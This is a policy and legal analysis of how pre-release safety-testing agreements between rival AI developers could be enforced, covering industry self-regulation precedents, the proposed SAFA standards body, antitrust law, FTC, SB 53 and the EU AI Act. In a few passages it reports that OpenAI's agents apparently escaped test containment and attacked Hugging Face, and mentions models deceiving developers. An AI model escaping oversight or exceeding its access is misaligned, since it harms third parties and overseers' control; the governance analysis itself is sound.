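The chemical industry provides an example of companies making promises without punishing those that broke them. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Their trade association required every member to accept the programme's codes on pollution, accidents and the safe handling of chemicals. In the early years, members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

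Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports on toxic releases that federal law requires, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared every plant with others of its size and type. Members' plants did not improve faster than those of non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly.

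This kind of comparison cannot fully separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. Heavy polluters may join because they most need a better reputation. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

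But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), a companion study by the same two researchers, found that membership in the programme cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the company and impossible to hide, while slightly higher emissions are neither. If that is right, a joint testing agreement without penalties might stop North from launching a model that would embarrass it within days, but not from quietly supplying a poor safeguards-off version.

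Expulsion may also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in 2003 and found that Responsible Care tended to attract the worse polluters, whereas a forestry programme that did expel members tended to attract cleaner companies, although a sample of four is too small to establish the pattern. In the mid-2000s, the chemical association began requiring its members to be certified by outside auditors.

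### Brokers who need their membership

The model AI executives mention most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that disciplines American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or bar them. Unlike INPO, FINRA doesn't need to rely on private embarrassment, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to belong to it, so an expelled broker has to leave the business.

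The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that FINRA works only because it has the support of the SEC and nearly a century of securities law, and that it enforces laws passed by Congress and the industry's own standards. Without that support, FINRA would have little power. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by the broker John Fiero that FINRA had no authority to sue in court for unpaid fines. Brokers who want to stay in business pay anyway, because FINRA can shut them out of the industry if they don't.

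FINRA may be too lenient, even with a statute behind it. Kahn collected the main complaints. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement head, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. This is the same calculation as North's with the $60 million. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG works for lawyers in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but it is still striking that FINRA restricted no firms at all. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately and expects an AI version without an agency behind it to be weaker still, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

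### Which of these conditions AI developers share

| Industry | What gave discipline its force | Do AI developers share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds and cotton | Expelled traders lost most of their business | Mostly no, because developers sell to customers and not to each other |
| Nuclear power | One accident could hurt every operator, and a regulator could close plants | Partly: they share the danger, but no US regulator has comparable powers |
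| Chemicals, early years | Very little | Yes, they have very little too |
| Stockbroking | A law makes membership a condition of doing business | No |

AI developers have some advantages in enforcing agreements without a court. Few companies are at the frontier, launches are public, and the developers know each other's products well. They also increasingly suffer for each other's mistakes. 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made industry standards more urgent for Google and Anthropic as well.

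Some rival developers also depend on one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that big technology companies are among Anthropic's largest investors, suppliers and customers. A supplier that threatened to switch off a developer's computers would have far more leverage than South, which can only refuse to share a model. But this would give one competitor an alarming amount of power over another, and if the supplier carried out the threat, customers who had done nothing wrong would lose their service.

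Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers compete with one another for customers. An INPO inspector can be generous to a plant that will never take his employer's customers. It is harder for South's engineers to be generous when the product they are inspecting may take South's customers next month.

### Musk's plan for rivals to test and publish

According to Fladgate, Elon Musk proposed in September that competing developers test one another's models before release. If a rival found a problem and the developer did not fix it, the rival would publish the problem. The plan is very close to what North and South have agreed, but it relies on publicity and the fear of lawsuits rather than on a contract or an industry body.

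Publication affects the current launch, which is an advantage over withholding a model. If announcing an unfixed problem halved North's $60 million gain, the weight North would have to give the next round would fall from 0.91 to 0.83. Publicity would also deter a company that expects no next round, as long as it still has customers to lose.

A description of an unfixed weakness is useful to attackers, so South should publish only that a serious finding remains open, what kind of harm it concerns and when North learnt of it. It should give the technical details only to the auditor and the authorities. Readers would then have to trust South, which has an interest in selling them its own model. The auditor could prevent the crudest abuses by confirming that South's test does what South claims.

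Musk's proposal relies on developers to hand over their models voluntarily, which is the hardest step. A rival can't publish problems in a model it has never received. A developer that expects bad publicity or a lawsuit after a warning can avoid both by handing over its model late, as North did. The plan would therefore need to require rivals to publish when a developer hasn't given them access, as well as when it hasn't fixed a problem.

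### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more elaborate plan on 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, with federal oversight and a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money because testing at this scale requires expensive staff and computers.

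The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, and they would update their tests about every three months. Hassabis wants them to design their own tests, unseen by developers, so that nobody can train a model to pass. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

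The length of the voluntary stage matters a great deal, because the body would have almost no sanction during it. Hassabis suggests that being a "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige, but a company would earn that title by building a powerful model, so as he describes it, North would keep the title even if it sent the body nothing. The body could fix this by reserving the title for companies that share on time and taking it away from those that don't.

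He also does not say who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory, or by when. Kahn's magazine, Fortune, quoted Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, as saying that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

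The plan was popular among executives. Kahn listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters, and Sam Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. But Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from the first day to block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). His version would not have depended on North wanting to remain a member.

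### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: still a plan

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). This looked possible for a few days in July. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with help from industry. The SEC would have overseen the regulator.

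The government's part then stalled. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had objected publicly, and a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

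Nine days later, The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

As of early December 2026, there is no good evidence that SAFA exists as a working organisation, has members or has tested anything. One news aggregator has reported that it has already launched, but this is probably a mistake. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described it on 28 September as a plan whose enforcement powers nobody had set out, and Stan could not independently verify the original story. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among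 ideas that people had floated.

李's account is the fullest description of what SAFA might do. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and work out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. The last task could be the most useful for a company in South's position. Developers have repeatedly interpreted their own promises in whatever way let them launch, and SAFA could at least give a second opinion.

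The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. It was also still discussing possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

People involved expected Meta and many developers of open models to stay outside the first round of assessments, but they thought SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how, since a private body can discipline only the companies that join it, and Zuckerberg has shown little wish to join. If Meta stays out, every member that delays a launch for testing gives Meta a few weeks without competition from that model.

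### Fears of capture, and the replies

Critics fear capture, in which the companies take control of the body that should oversee them. SAFA might go easy on its founders, or its founders might use it against everyone else.

A tester paid by the developers might be lenient with them. Nguyen and colleagues compare such a tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving people from outside the industry a majority on its board. But Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that these members acquire conflicts of interest over time, so the board may not have an independent majority in practice. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst whom Kahn quoted, called Hassabis's proposal "a self-serving roadmap". Stan noted that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough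 for AI.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has the opposite complaint. In September, he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objected to who writes the rules, not to having rules. Cohere later signed the Paris call, so Gomez is evidently willing to promise some independent testing. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, shares the concern that policymakers could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. Steele, a former US Treasury official, would accept a self-regulatory body as a small part of a wider system of public rules.

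Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Even an incorruptible SAFA could find that North had skipped the safeguards-off tests and be unable to do anything about it.

Supporters have decent answers to some of these objections. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, and put open-source representatives on the board. His argument for industry funding is also hard to dismiss, because a tester that can't pay for top engineers or enough computing time won't find much. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, defends voluntary commitments because companies and government can adapt them as the technology changes.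 It also thinks an auditor's report could later help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Kahn was unenthusiastic but concluded that a FINRA for AI might be the closest thing to regulation available under the current administration.

Exempting start-ups below the threshold addresses Gomez's complaint better than it addresses the risk of leniency. But his company, Cohere, hopes to reach the frontier, and by then its competitors would have written the tests. A few board seats for open-source representatives might not change that.

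The most useful proposals for reducing leniency by testers concern money and access. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested" entirely from outside the industry. They would also cover funding and access to models, including those used only internally, in one multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. Today a developer usually grants access one release at a time, so a tester that publishes an unwelcome result may wonder whether it will get the next model.

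SAFA could adopt both ideas without help from Congress. It could also collect five years of contributions from each founder in advance, which would protect its budget if it criticised one of them. That founder could still leave. North would lose its money, its certificate and the other members' test results, but it would launch anyway if the launch was worth more to it than all of those.

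## Limits that competition law sets on sanctions among rivals

Five partners that all stopped cooperating with North would deter it far better than South could alone. But they would also be competitors who had agreed to hurt another competitor. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts such agreements, so a sanction strong enough to deter North might give it grounds to sue.

### Why punishing a rival is riskier than testing it

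Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, a legal publication, courts apply it in two ways. They condemn some agreements, such as a pact to fix prices, "per se", meaning without asking whether the companies had good reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

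Joint testing has a good chance of being upheld under the rule of reason because South's findings help North sell a safer model, and each company still decides for itself what to build and what to charge. A sanction, however, works by making it harder for North to sell, and North's rivals may gain the customers it loses. When five companies act against a sixth, a judge cannot easily tell whether they were worried about safety or about their own sales.

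Joint testing also carries some antitrust risk. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers even from clearly beneficial cooperation. One risk for North and South is that a competitor could use notice of a release date to time its own launch. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places sharing release timing much closer to the legal limit than sharing technical information about threats.

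Sending the date through the auditor would not necessarily help. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates by feeding private data into shared software. South should give North's release date only to its testing team and keep it from anyone who plans South's launches.

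In the United States, a company that wins an antitrust case can collect three times its loss, and it can demand the whole sum from any one of the companies that took part in the violation. If five partners illegally delayed North's launch by 12 working days and cost it $60 million, any one of them could be liable for the full $180 million.

### Three Supreme Court cases on private discipline

In the 1930s, American dress designers tried to stop other manufacturers from copying their work. Members of the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books and fined members that broke the rules. It had trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. Its members sold more than 60% of women's garments priced at $10.75 or more wholesale.

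In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to end the guild's boycott over copied designs. It held that even if copying was unlawful, a private group could not set up its own tribunals to punish it. The Court also held that the FTC could refuse to hear evidence that the scheme was reasonable.

A testing body with an auditor, fines and an appeal panel looks uncomfortably similar to the Guild. The testing body's members should never ask cloud companies, chip makers or customers to stop dealing with North, even after a fair hearing. A good cause did not excuse the Guild's members for jointly cutting shops off from goods they needed.

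Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange, relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and would not tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this joint refusal would be illegal outright unless federal securities law excused it. Securities law gave the exchange some power to police members' dealings with nonmembers, but the exchange could not rely on that power because it had denied Silver notice, reasons and a chance to respond.

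If Congress gave an AI standards body powers like FINRA's, the body would therefore have to follow fair procedures to keep its protection from competition law. SAFA, the planned standards body, has no such statute, so even perfect procedures would not give it the protection that the exchange lost.

The Supreme Court was more tolerant in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers bought stock through a cooperative, which expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse but no longer received a share of its profits. The Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because buying together usually makes small shops more efficient and a cooperative needs rules. It would have done so only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its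 competitors needed to compete. The lack of a hearing made no difference because no statute required one.

This case gives an AI standards body reasonable freedom to expel a member, as long as a developer can do business without belonging. If buyers began to insist on the body's certificate, expulsion would be much harder to defend in court. A hearing is still sensible because it forces the body to record its reasons before any lawsuit.

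### What US statutes protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. It also lets companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing limit claims to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act covers several kinds of testing, so the exchange between North and South has a reasonable claim to protection. However, Congress mainly had in mind companies that develop something together, and North and South develop their models separately.

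*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the Act only partly protects agreements to slow AI development. The Act mostly excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or distributes its own products. It would almost certainly not cover a demand that North postpone a launch, and it might not cover the standstill that postpones a launch when access is late.

In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies. To qualify, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and decisions by consensus. The law protects the body when it writes standards or checks products against them, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. SAFA could therefore avoid triple damages while its founders still faced them. A group of three companies that wrote its rules in private would probably not qualify.

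### European rules on standards

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a violation. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair terms.

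The condition that compliance be voluntary is hard for an enforcement body to meet. Penalties for non-compliance do not make a testing standard illegal, but the body can no longer presume that the standard is lawful and must be ready to justify its effects. The guidelines also give an example of a clear violation, in which a manufacturers' association sets a standard and then presses outsiders not to sell products that fail it.

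European judges have sometimes accepted private penalties that serve a public purpose. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their doping bans under competition law and lost, because the bans served fair sport and were not excessive. But in a 2023 case about a skating federation that threatened to ban skaters for entering rival competitions, the EU's highest court ruled that this defence is not available when the object of an agreement is to restrict competition. A body that expelled a developer to keep tests honest could cite *Meca-Medina* if the penalty was proportionate to the breach.

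The Commission has also punished companies for jointly holding back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers that jointly delayed a model for safety testing would have a much better motive, but they would still have to show that customers benefited and that the joint delay was indispensable. Indispensability is difficult to show if each company could have delayed its own model.

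### Four sanctions, from safest to riskiest

No court has decided how these rules apply to sanctions among AI developers, so the following ranking is an estimate based on the older cases.

| Sanction | Risk if South acts alone | Risk if several rivals act together |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the exchange of tests | Very low | Moderate |
| Publishing a failure | Low, if accurate | Low to moderate |
| Expulsion from a standards body | Does not apply | Moderate; high if buyers insist on membership |
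| Demanding that a release be delayed | Low, if North remains free to refuse | High |

**Ending the exchange of tests.** US courts generally let a company choose its own partners unless it is protecting a monopoly. South can therefore stop sharing its models with North, as their contract allows, with little legal risk. If five partners stop in the same week, North's lawyers will look for emails in which the partners agreed to stop. Each partner should have its own contract with North, read the auditor's finding and decide without consulting the others. Separate decisions deter North less than a joint threat would, because North may hope that two or three partners will keep sharing. Even a joint refusal might survive a legal challenge under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, because North can still sell models without its rivals' tests.

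**Publishing a failure.** Accurate information helps buyers choose, which is good for competition. But a competitor may present its own sales pitch as a neutral finding, as happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An executive of a company that made boiler safety devices also helped run the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. The auditor's notice about North should therefore give only the facts, with no advice on whether to buy, and North's competitors should have no part in the decision to publish it.

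A standards body can reduce the legal risk of expelling North by keeping North's competitors off the panel that decides and by telling North how it can return. It could also keep testing expelled companies' models for a fee and certify the models that pass. Expulsion would then no longer shut North out of any market, but it would also do little to deter North from breaking the agreement.

When rivals jointly demand a delay, they are trying to keep a product off the market, and safety is a weak defense for that in American law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because companies cannot defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Rivals that wanted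 North to wait could try to distinguish the case by arguing that a short delay improves the product and that competition continues afterwards. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the antitrust problem for AI safety, although it might also be among the most valuable kinds of cooperation.

The standstill is also an agreement about release dates, which is a serious weakness in North and South's contract. Their best defence is that testing before release is impossible without it. The standstill also applies equally to both companies, and its fixed length gives neither a veto. It is most vulnerable when North never provides access, because the contract then bars the release indefinitely. The companies should let North end the standstill by having a neutral evaluator test both versions for the same period. Otherwise, if South asks a judge to block the launch, North will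 reply that the clause is illegal.

South and its partners could act together more safely by taking their findings to officials and asking them to seek a delay. US law protects competitors that jointly ask the government to intervene, even when they would profit from the intervention.

### The dispute over a waiver

The heads of the largest developers disagreed publicly about whether they needed permission to cooperate. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress. He conceded that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety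 conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane also saw no need for a waiver. But he was defending safety talks already under way, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of development. Existing law probably allows the talks but may well forbid the limits.

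On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption protected the companies already in the market. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His predecessor Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law was sufficient. Kanter said it does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

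The Justice Department was more welcoming. Two days after Ferguson spoke, Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, said the government was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The existing guidance, from 2014, treats well-designed exchanges of technical threat information as unlikely to break the law. It would help South share a jailbreak with North, but it barely addresses whether South can help decide when North launches.

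The companies' requests seem to have grown after that. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the campaign for an exemption "a ruse". Congress was considering a much narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which would protect companies that share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As reported, the proposal does not cover joint punishment or delay.

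Official approval would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, not to each company slowing down on its own. Their evidence is largely public statements, and they may struggle to prove a loss. The Legal 500 reports that a judge recently dismissed a consumer claim that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Customers would have an easier case if rivals had forced North to postpone a finished model, since they could point to the delayed product.

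In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts, whose answers it published without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that regulators could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition.

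Several panellists recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. This would suit North and South if they asked before signing, because an answer can take months and a dispute over a launch lasts days. A private plaintiff could still sue, though a judge might find the letter persuasive.

In November, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require testing and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. If a law like this imposed the delay, North's rivals would not have to agree on one among themselves.

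## What public law can enforce that a private agreement cannot

South cannot collect a fine on the public's behalf, and rivals who tried to punish North together would risk an antitrust suit. A public authority can fine North without that risk. It can also act against a developer that never signed an agreement, demand documents before any trial, and impose penalties that no American court would enforce in a contract. But hardly any law gives South the time with North's unreleased model that it bargained for.

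### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

Breaking a contract is normally a private matter, but the authorities can act when a company misleads people about it. Suppose North's website says that another developer tests every North model for 20 working days before release, and North then launches a model after 8. South can sue over the 12 missing days, and the authorities can take action against North over the misleading statement on its website.

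Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that North meant to deceive anyone. Materiality might be the hardest part to prove. A hospital that chose North for its safety record could easily testify that the testing mattered, but someone who plans holidays with the free version probably never read the page.

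The FTC has enforced voluntary promises in this way before. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained an order against it in 2012. After Facebook violated the order, it had to pay $5 billion in 2019. In a first case the FTC can often get little more than an order to stop, so North might pay nothing until it broke its promise a second time.

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about exaggerated advertising. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC accused it of never testing whether the service matched a human lawyer. The FTC has not accused a frontier developer of misdescribing its safety tests in any publicly known case.

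Securities law protects investors in much the same way. An investor who sues under the main anti-fraud rule has to prove that North knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement about its testing and that the statement caused the investor a loss. The SEC can bring a case without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. If North sells shares to the public, buyers can also sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that North knew it was false.

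But an early launch may well raise North's share price, and investors would then lose nothing until an accident happens or the truth comes out. The SEC has so far used these rules against firms that exaggerated their use of AI. In 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000. No securities case over a frontier developer's testing promises is publicly known either.

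### How California's SB 53 can turn a testing promise into a duty

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

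AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If North promises in its framework to give South 20 working days with both versions of every model but gives it only 8, North breaks the law as well as its contract. California's Attorney General would need to prove what North promised in the framework and what it did, and South's access log would help show both.

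North chooses what to promise, though, and can make the promise vague or withdraw it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so North might drop the promise the day before a launch and publish the change a month later. The Attorney General could argue that North had to follow the published version until it published a replacement. We know of no court that has decided the point.

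SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. North could therefore defend an honest mistake about the number of testing days, but not a claim that South had tested a safeguards-off version that South never received.

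One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to avoid discussing the subject. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but it applies less to the report that a large developer must publish by the time it releases a new model, because the developer has to summarise its risk assessments there and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

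The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the reduction among lawmakers' changes, along with the good-faith exemption and narrower definitions of some incidents. If launching early earns North $60 million, a $1 million fine is small by comparison. The penalty section contains no cure period, although a developer that learns more about an incident may amend its report.

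The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, according to Fortune (2026). The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

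### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, but he relied mainly on older laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53 involve actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer in a way that greatly raises catastrophic risk.

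Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. To prove deception under the Unfair Competition Law, he must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. He alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. To prove public nuisance, he must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights. Officials have brought public nuisance claims against polluters and makers of lead paint, but it is much less certain that such a claim covers a badly contained software test.

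He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. South would struggle to get either remedy under its contract with North. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. None of the allegations has gone to trial.

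The case also gives some idea of how fast public enforcement moves. Several states sent OpenAI a letter dated 4 August, about three weeks after the attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena around the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued about four months after the attack, which is quick for a case this complicated but would be far too slow for South, which had eight working days.

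Even a subpoena may not produce much at first. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If Bonta is right, the state learned little in two months, and South's auditor, who can read North's incident log whenever the contract allows, may learn more in a week.

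Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's Attorney General, for example, relies on the state's deceptive-practices law. These cases could help settle how courts interpret a developer's public assurances about safety, though they have little to do with testing between developers.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. If a model was on the market before the rules began to apply, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

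The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, but does not have to let a rival test it. The developer must also reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A Code of Practice, written by independent experts with help from industry and others, gives more detail. Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. They also send the Commission a report on the model by the day of release. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it promptly supplies an interim version, which works much like a cure period. For a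 serious cybersecurity breach, the first incident report is due within five days.

The Code is voluntary, and breaching it does not automatically violate the Act. But a signatory can use the Code to show compliance, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

The Commission's powers go far beyond South's:

- It can demand documents and information.
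- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access through an API or to the source code.
- It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
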